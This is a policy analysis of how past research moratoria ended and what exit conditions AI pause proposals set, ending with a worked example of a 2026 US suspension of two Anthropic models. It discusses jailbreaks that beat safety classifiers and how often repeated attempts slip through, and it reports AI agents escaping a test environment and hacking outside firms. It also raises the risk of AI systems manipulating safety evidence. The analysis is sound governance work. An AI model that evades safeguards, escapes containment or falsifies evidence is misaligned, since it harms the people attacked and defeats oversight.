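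Sendai fits the procedural rule well. When the authority published its draft approval in July 2014, its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said the review had checked whether the plant met the requirements, but he declined to call it safe. Still, the procedure required each owner to produce evidence by reassessing the largest earthquake and tsunami its site might face. In November 2024 the authority rejected Tsuruga 2 because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The new rules allowed the industry to reopen, but evidence about each site helped decide which reactors could run. Ohi fits less well, since it restarted before the lasting rules existed, through a hurried procedure and because of a feared power shortage.

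### Why procedures so often come first

One explanation is that researchers could get the evidence only by doing the halted work. If so, we would expect pauses to end on evidence when there is another way to get it. Philippe Kourilsky described this problem at Asilomar, and an FDA official called the same problem in pig transplants "the chicken and the egg syndrome". AI Impacts makes the same complaint about climate engineering, where opponents cite a lack of safety evidence after blocking the experiments that might supply it. Herzog and Parson disagree about the laboratory cases, arguing that the main risk was a failure of containment, which people could assess without continuing the dangerous experiments.

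Researchers could have gathered much of the safety evidence during the pauses. The feeding studies of E. coli K-12 did not require any of the halted work, and the government could have collected laboratory accident records throughout the 2014 pause. It did not, and that pause ended on a policy without them. Tumor virus DNA was an exception, because the polyoma study was itself the kind of experiment scientists had deferred. A pause can therefore block the research needed to answer some safety questions, but this does not explain why officials left answerable ones unanswered.

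A more charitable explanation is that people called these pauses because rules were missing, so rules were the proper remedy. Dratwa and Prainsack (2019), in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, write that governments and scientists tend to use moratoria when they do not object to a technology in principle but need time to learn under what circumstances it would be safe. If so, the founding documents should ask for rules, and most do. The 1974 letter asked NIH for guidelines, and the 2014 announcement asked for a policy. The pig hold is a useful check on this explanation because draft rules already existed. In that case the FDA asked for tests, and trials resumed as companies satisfied the agency.

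This explanation accounts for a good deal, but a stated exit condition is unreliable evidence of what was missing, because officials may choose one they know they can meet. In 2014 the Cambridge Working Group asked for a credible risk assessment, and three months later the government promised a deliberative process and a policy.

Officials can finish a procedure by deciding to, but no one can order a reassuring result. Even when officials schedule an assessment, as the countries in the ocean dumping case did, they can't schedule its conclusion. Procedures can also run late. The last two gain-of-function pauses both overran, partly because officials were slow to write the rules.

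Whether the delay hurts the people deciding may explain the timing better. If so, pauses that hurt them should be shorter. The scientists at Asilomar and the flu researchers had stopped their own work, and Carter feared both an energy shortage and an election. Those pauses lasted between 7 and 17 months. The officials behind the other three pauses lost little by waiting, and those have lasted from 19 months to more than six years. AI Impacts suggests that such officials wait because regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. The two ranges don't overlap, but there are only six cases, and the person who sorted them already knew how long each pause had lasted. Unit 1 also stayed shut partly because operators had cheated on their examinations.

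Finally, the procedures may have ended pauses by making the work safer, but safeguards explain why particular experiments or plants had to wait better than they explain why whole pauses ended. If safeguards had ended the pauses, work should have restarted only once they existed. Many recombinant DNA experiments did have to wait for a weakened host, and pig trials had to wait for virus tests. But the vote at Asilomar came before anyone had built the weakened bacteria, Sequoyah started up with its hydrogen problem unsolved, and the P3CO framework mostly added reviewers.

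The most likely explanation combines several of these causes: people who worried about risk asked for rules, officials preferred a condition they could meet themselves, and how much was lost by waiting affected how quickly they met it. A moratorium can still end on evidence. Unit 1, the weakened bacteria and the pig virus tests all involved a narrow question that someone had the means to answer and a body with the authority to act on the answer. No one had the means to answer the broad questions about how dangerous the activity was, and no body had the authority to act on an answer.

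## What AI pause proposals say would end the pause

Most proposals to pause AI development either make restarting depend on evidence about the whole hazard or don't define what would allow it. Few past pauses ended because of evidence that broad, and few of the AI proposals say who could declare that it had been found.

### Six months and a set of protocols

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 and the best-known early proposal, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the labs didn't stop quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

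This is mainly a procedural condition, but it includes a very high standard. The protocols were supposed to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meeting that standard literally would take strong evidence about systems nobody had built yet. In a footnote, however, the signers supported the phrase with an international principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to satisfy. A drug with a rare but serious side effect may pose no unreasonable risk, though nobody would call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The signers also didn't specify who would judge the protocols, or what would happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

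Another footnote in the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" lists gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused. The American funding pause had ended more than five years before the letter, when the health department adopted a review process without knowing how often laboratory staff get infected. That precedent supports the idea that protocols can end a pause, but it gives no reason to expect proof of safety to come with them.

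No industry-wide pause followed. When the six months ended that September, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and the debate shifted to what governments should do.

### Waiting for evidence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a shorter statement with an exit condition that is much harder to meet. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is strong public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text.

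The scientific condition requires evidence, as judged by the scientific community. The words "will be done" require more than the existence of a safe method, because scientists could agree that one exists and still doubt that the company closest to superintelligence would use it.

Public buy-in depends on how much risk people will accept, so no experiment could meet that condition. But a scientific consensus might persuade much of the public. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

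As in the dispute over whaling, a favorable finding might not satisfy some of the signers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", but the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and monitor runs above 10²². They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

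In their explanation of the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting these restrictions, and they present the list as open to debate. The first two are that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has been solving problems for years, and that there is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. The others are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. The track record and the consensus would be evidence, the controls would be added safeguards, and the project would be a procedural settlement.

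The treaty's articles on revision and duration contain none of these conditions. The treaty would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could amend it by consensus. The halt could therefore legally end whenever those two governments agreed, regardless of progress in alignment research. A country could also withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still act against it, by force as a last resort.

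Researchers could build an excellent track record under the treaty and still miss the original hazard, a weakness Philippe Kourilsky would have recognized from Asilomar. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in far more capable systems, but the treaty would limit researchers to weaker ones. The monitored project might get around this by raising capabilities in small steps, but that would mean resuming some of the halted work before researchers had the evidence.

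A consensus on safety also looks distant. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most put the chance below 10 percent, but that is far from a consensus that the work will be safe.

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California added another condition based on evidence. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the leading labs to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify. They want the labs to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems.

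It is hard to see how anyone would show that safety research is progressing faster than capabilities, because the two kinds of progress have no common unit. Slowing capabilities would also help meet the condition, even if researchers solved no additional safety problems. If labs halved the speed at which capabilities improve and safety research continued as before, safety progress would be twice as fast relative to capabilities. Safety research could progress faster than capabilities for a year and still be far behind.

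### Proposals that leave the end open

*When AI builds itself*, a report the AI developer Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, describes AI systems that might soon design and train their own successors. It argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. Anthropic expects it would join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Presumably it would also resume if it found that they had resumed, but then the pause would have collapsed rather than met a condition for ending. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but the report doesn't specify any of these.

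Employees of the leading AI companies also did not say what would end a pause. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026, they instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 employee signatures by the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

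Since the signers did not call for a pause, they did not strictly need an exit condition. They did say that society might need to buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues also work, thinks security measures will be futile once AI systems are really improving themselves. If Soares is right, having those measures ready would be a bad reason to end a pause.

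In comments collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, the signers suggest quite different endings. A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes wants the option to slow down until people can test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks an indefinite ban might be needed. A colleague of Carroll's promised to fight against "endless unachievable gates to proceed". Mowshowitz says the wording let people sign without agreeing on the risks or on whether to act yet. An exit condition would have made that harder, because the signers would have had to agree on what would end a pause.

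### From a promise to pause to an argument for safety

AI companies have also written rules for halting their own work. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed tying pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities, and pointed out that earlier calls for a moratorium had not done so. They cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such tests are better for starting a pause than for ending one. A model that can help design a weapon will probably still be able to when the lab retests it, so the decision to resume has to depend on something else, such as safeguards.

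According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Adding those protections would presumably have ended the pause.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic removed its exit condition before any such pause had tested it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise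 the policy, though it was easy to think the commitment was binding. A company that sets its own exit condition can therefore change it to end a pause.

In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the industry, it recommends that developers whose systems cross a danger threshold make a "strong argument" that those systems will not cause particular kinds of catastrophe. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

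A lab would cross one of the thresholds if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would then have to argue, among other things, that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind that argument, so Anthropic wants the lab to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar role when it reviewed reactors after Fukushima. But Anthropic commits to following these recommendations for the industry only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

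In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later said developers might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". That would mean waiting for added safeguards, most of them outside OpenAI's control.

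| Proposal or policy | What would end the pause | Kind of condition | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months, and audited safety protocols | Date and procedure | Nobody named |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Evidence and public consent | Nobody named |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | An amendment; the commentary suggests evidence, safeguards and a monitored project | Procedure in the articles, a mixture in the commentary | At first, the United States and China |
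| Report by Anthropic, June 2026 | Left open | None | Nobody named |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Left open, since the signers proposed no pause | None | Nobody named |
| Policy of Anthropic, July 2026 | A strong argument for safety | Evidence, reviewed through a procedure | Preferably outside bodies |
| Statement by Bores and colleagues, September 2026 | Safety progress demonstrably ahead of the capabilities race | Evidence | Nobody named, though third parties would verify the framework |

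Of these proposals, only the draft treaty gives particular parties the authority to end a halt, and it lets them do so without any of the evidence Scher and colleagues would want.

### What would make a good condition

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) contains the most systematic attempt to choose an exit condition. Finke first looked for precedents in nine agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them states criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has met its goal. They mostly set out how a member can leave when the goal has not been met. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't accept that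 it has left.

Countries meant several of these treaties to last forever, which makes the finding less surprising. Governments that gave up biological weapons, for example, did not plan to make them again once the danger had passed. The survey strongly suggests that negotiators of an AI pause would have no standard clause to copy, but it gives little reason to think such a clause would fail.

Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that limits the computing power used to train an AI model. Signatories would raise the limit in steps as conditions were met. Finke judges possible conditions by four standards:

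- *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks whether people have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to block it.
- *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

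Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments take the risk from AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. The ratings are Finke's own judgments.

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
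| No incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Leaving the condition for later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with the risk, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. A global project would still need rules for its own work, and any country whose membership was required could hold everyone else up. Even without an exit condition, the parties could end the agreement by unanimous consent. (Finke's text calls the precedent for that option low, although the table rates it medium.)

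The medium accuracy rating seems too high for a condition based on incidents. Finke cites 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A year with few incidents under the limits would also be poor evidence of what would happen without them, as Finke acknowledges.

Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, rates high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into something people can check. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limits, but governments might weigh the risks differently and reject its estimate. The council could instead set specific problems to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, or explaining all its outputs in terms of concepts people can understand.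 Many developers treat such proofs as out of reach, and interpretability researchers have not agreed on what counts as a complete explanation.

Practical tests are easier to define, but they can make a system seem safer than it is. Finke describes a 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. Testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get past the filters, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the public was invited to try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the exit condition had been that no tester did so in 3,000 hours of testing, signatories would have declared it met and learned within a week that the filters could be beaten.

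Company safety policies don't solve this problem either. Finke points out that these policies contain necessary conditions for releasing a model and urges companies to develop sufficient ones. Failure to meet a necessary condition can justify continuing a pause, but meeting it isn't enough to justify ending the pause.

### Testing Finke's five-year plan

Finke recommends writing the condition for ending a pause later, because nobody can yet write an accurate one. The limits would start immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society, and the signatories would have to agree to them. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any signatory could withdraw after extraordinary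 events with four months' notice.

The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which countries committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later. Finke reverses the order, setting the restrictions first and the terms for loosening them afterward.

This plan is a procedural settlement with a deadline. Finke doesn't rate it for accuracy or verifiability, which is fair because both depend on what the organization eventually writes. But Finke ranks accuracy above all other criteria, so the ratings can't show that this plan is better than the alternatives.

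Suppose the United States, China and their allies sign in January 2028. In 2031 the organization proposes conditions, and one government rejects them as too strict. The five-year term ends in January 2033. An extension requires agreement, so on the most natural reading that government can refuse it and let the limits lapse, even though nobody has found AI to be any safer. If everyone accepts the extension, the dispute returns in January 2035, and Finke does not specify what happens then. The default therefore favors the government that most wants to resume, whereas the treaty by Scher and colleagues favors the council member that most wants to continue the halt, because the halt stays in force until all members agree to change it.

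The danger could also grow while the organization was working. Finke accepts that a limit on computing power would not stop progress in training methods and data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model trained at the original limit would be as capable as one that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. The limit would probably slow this progress, since researchers need computing power for experiments, but even a twofold annual improvement would amount to a factor of 32 over five years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research.

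Finke keeps the notice period short so that signatories can respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, since companies have built a frontier data center in as little as four months. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. But a signatory that had changed its mind could also use the clause by describing its reasons as extraordinary.

The best argument for the plan is that people may write better conditions after watching safety research proceed under the limits for a few years. Past pauses give this some support. The American risk analysis of 2015 helped officials identify the riskiest gain-of-function experiments better than they could have when the funding pause began. The plan would also let governments act before they agreed on what they feared most. It is more realistic than waiting for a consensus and more useful than setting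 only an end date. Its main weakness is that the signatories could reach the deadline with neither the evidence nor an agreement on what evidence they needed.

### Is a pause without exit criteria only a deferral?

Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, responded to Anthropic's report in June 2026 with *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. Hahn argues that without exit criteria, "a pause is merely a deferral". Hahn asks what alignment research would have to achieve before work could resume, how well people would need to understand what happens inside AI systems, and which institutions would have to exist and who would verify them.

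Hahn describes the report as a call for a worldwide pause, but Anthropic asked for the *option* of one. The objection is still fair, because Anthropic says a credible pause needs these terms. Hahn also thinks the rivalry between the United States and China makes a pause unlikely, and cites a US government order from that month that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models.

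Some reply that nobody can specify the criteria yet. In its July policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a system has become dangerous, or on which protections will be needed. Finke agrees that measuring preparedness is an open problem. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed now would give many contradictory answers, but that their views will converge as the risks become clearer.

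This reply is convincing about technical thresholds, as the five-day failure of the filters suggests. It is much less convincing about who decides and what happens if they can't agree, because governments could settle both questions without knowing anything more about AI. The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium asked for an advisory committee and a meeting early the next year, even though nobody had yet built a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

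By writing "merely," Hahn also assumes that a deferral achieves little. It could achieve a good deal if safety research continued in the meantime, and AI may be making that research faster. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance was recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. However, humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

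A few months of delay may be more valuable now than in 2023 if someone uses them to study the hazard. American officials did not use the gain-of-function funding pause to collect laboratory accident records.

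## A worked example: the 18-day suspension of two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest AI models, and 18 days later it lifted the restriction. This halted access to the models but did not halt AI development, and the government published no exit condition. But unlike the broader pauses people have proposed, this halt has ended, and there are dates and letters recording how, so the four questions used on the earlier moratoria can be applied to it too.

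Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one system. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert, so the company offered it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers to filter out dangerous requests.

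Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Amazon researchers soon reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

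### An order with no stated end

Lutnick's order was to apply "until further notice", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could apply for licenses, but Lutnick set no test for ending the licensing requirement.

Officials originally feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The jailbreak mattered because it might give such users abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold.

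Outside the letter, officials described three different conditions for ending the suspension. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak so that Fable 5 could return. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials privately promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. The first condition depended on the government's defenses, the second on Anthropic's safeguards, and the third on officials' own judgment of whether their concerns had been met.

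### The reasons each side gave

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. In his letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards.

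On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that his letter tied the decision to Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In a public post, he gave another reason, an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him saying it covered the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that the risks had changed since 12 June, but he did not say how.

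Anthropic put more weight on evidence and safeguards. It said that the jailbreak had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked, that it had blocked the jailbreak anyway, and that government testers thought highly of the safeguards. It then listed four commitments of its own.

Anthropic had reason to present the order as a mistake and itself as cooperative. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Anthropic's most credible statement is that the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary coding, because admitting this hurts the company commercially. Commerce also had reason to show that its pressure had produced something.

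### How much new evidence was there?

Anthropic tested eight other models, most of them its own. All eight, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the most serious result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. Many weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found.

This was only partly new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the first day of the halt, Anthropic had already written that other public models could do what the report showed. The later tests covered more models, and officials may have accepted the finding only after seeing the results. But people already knew the main claim, or at least could have checked it, on 12 June.

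Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and appeared to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, thought it should never have led to an export control. Administration officials, however, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the jailbreak had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, the tests on weaker models would not have addressed the officials' concern, but the officials offered no public evidence for their claim.

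Even if Anthropic is right, its tests show only that this jailbreak gave an attacker little extra help, and another might give much more. Like the ratios in the gain-of-function risk analysis, the tests also give only a comparison, but that is what officials needed to decide whether to restrict these two models and leave their rivals alone.

The second piece of evidence came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that verdict also applies to the old safeguards, it suggests that Commerce overestimated the danger on 12 June. It would then be new safety evidence in the full sense, provided that it changed the decision-makers' minds.

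The public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's verdict. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that administration officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. A favorable verdict from a government tester would normally be better evidence than the company's own tests, but here the company is the source for both.

### The new classifier

The clearest change during the halt was a new safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

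Blocking 99 percent of attempts offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63 percent. Anthropic says the few responses that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and its monitoring might also detect repeated attempts. The 99 percent figure applies only to the technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

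The classifier also explains little of why Mythos 5 could return. That version has fewer safeguards by design, and its main protection is that Anthropic and the government control who can use it.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's four commitments overlap with the three in Lutnick's letter, but they are more specific and go further.

| Anthropic's commitment | Closest commitment in Lutnick's letter |
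|---|---|
| Give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that it can test them before broad release | Work on protocols and standards for current and future models |
| Investigate serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for testing | Detect and address security risks, and report malicious activity |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | None |
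| Work with the government and other companies toward a common, voluntary standard for security and testing | Protocols and standards, but only for Anthropic's models |

Anthropic says the commitments build on nearly two years of testing with government partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, early access did not prevent the dispute, and promising more of it was a weak remedy unless the tests also improved.

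The common standard did not exist when the halt ended. Anthropic later published an early draft of one part, a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would probably have scored 0. A scale like this might have helped both sides see what they disagreed about on 12 June, but a company's draft cannot bind the government.

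The government also committed to little in the settlement. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane objects that he set no criteria for restoring it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the precise terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, but the objection is sound. Sequoyah's 1980 reactor license at least specified what the owner had to demonstrate and by when.

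### What nobody knew on 30 June

The main open question was whether someone could find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5, but on 12 June it had written that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

On 29 July, four weeks after the halt, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published independent evidence in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares the safeguards of four leading models under the same automated attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It broke the safeguards of two other companies' models for under $300 each. The comparison favours Fable 5 over its competitors, but it is much weaker evidence about the hazard in Lutnick's order, because a foreign intelligence service can spend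 far more than $14,000 and hire specialists to devise new attacks.

Anthropic has since relaxed part of the restriction. According to its 1 September *System Card* (2026), the successor model, Fable 5.1, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its safeguards also block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. The company kept a wide safety margin elsewhere because the new model is better at cyber tasks.

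### Was the order political?

The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Some observers therefore suspected that the June order was meant to punish the company. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness about national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

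Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but a source close to the company disputes this. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, so its concern extended beyond one company. The Center for AI Safety makes the best case that the concern was reasonable, arguing that Anthropic itself had judged the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for general release, so an easy way around Fable 5's safeguards would have been a real security problem.

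None of this proves retaliation. But officials complained about Anthropic's "recklessness" and a loss of trust as well as the jailbreak, which suggests that their relationship with the company also had to change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the talks to reduce friction, and Lutnick addressed his final letter to another executive, Tom Brown.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce the power to control remote use. The law firm thought there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a license requirement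 covering every foreigner in every country. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to block the order. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. A ruling against Commerce could have ended the halt without any new evidence, safeguard or agreement. The risk of losing gave officials a reason to settle, though there is no public sign that they acted sooner because of it.

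### What ended the suspension

The suspension most likely ended because of a negotiated procedural settlement and an added safeguard. Evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little help was not enough by itself. Anthropic had made that argument on the first day, and dozens of experts had backed it by the third, but the controls stayed in place for more than two weeks.

A promise to cooperate does not seem to have been enough either. Lutnick had Anthropic's commitment on protocols and standards by 26 June but kept Fable 5 restricted for four more days. Officials had asked from the start for a fix to the jailbreak, so they may have been waiting for the classifier or for CAISI to test it. They may also have been waiting for the other two commitments. The date the classifier was ready would help to distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic has not given it.

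If Sacks described the government's position accurately, the classifier might have been enough without the commitments. But Lutnick made the commitments a condition for keeping the controls off, so they probably mattered to the decision to lift the controls. Bad results from CAISI might well have prolonged the halt, even if good results did not end it.

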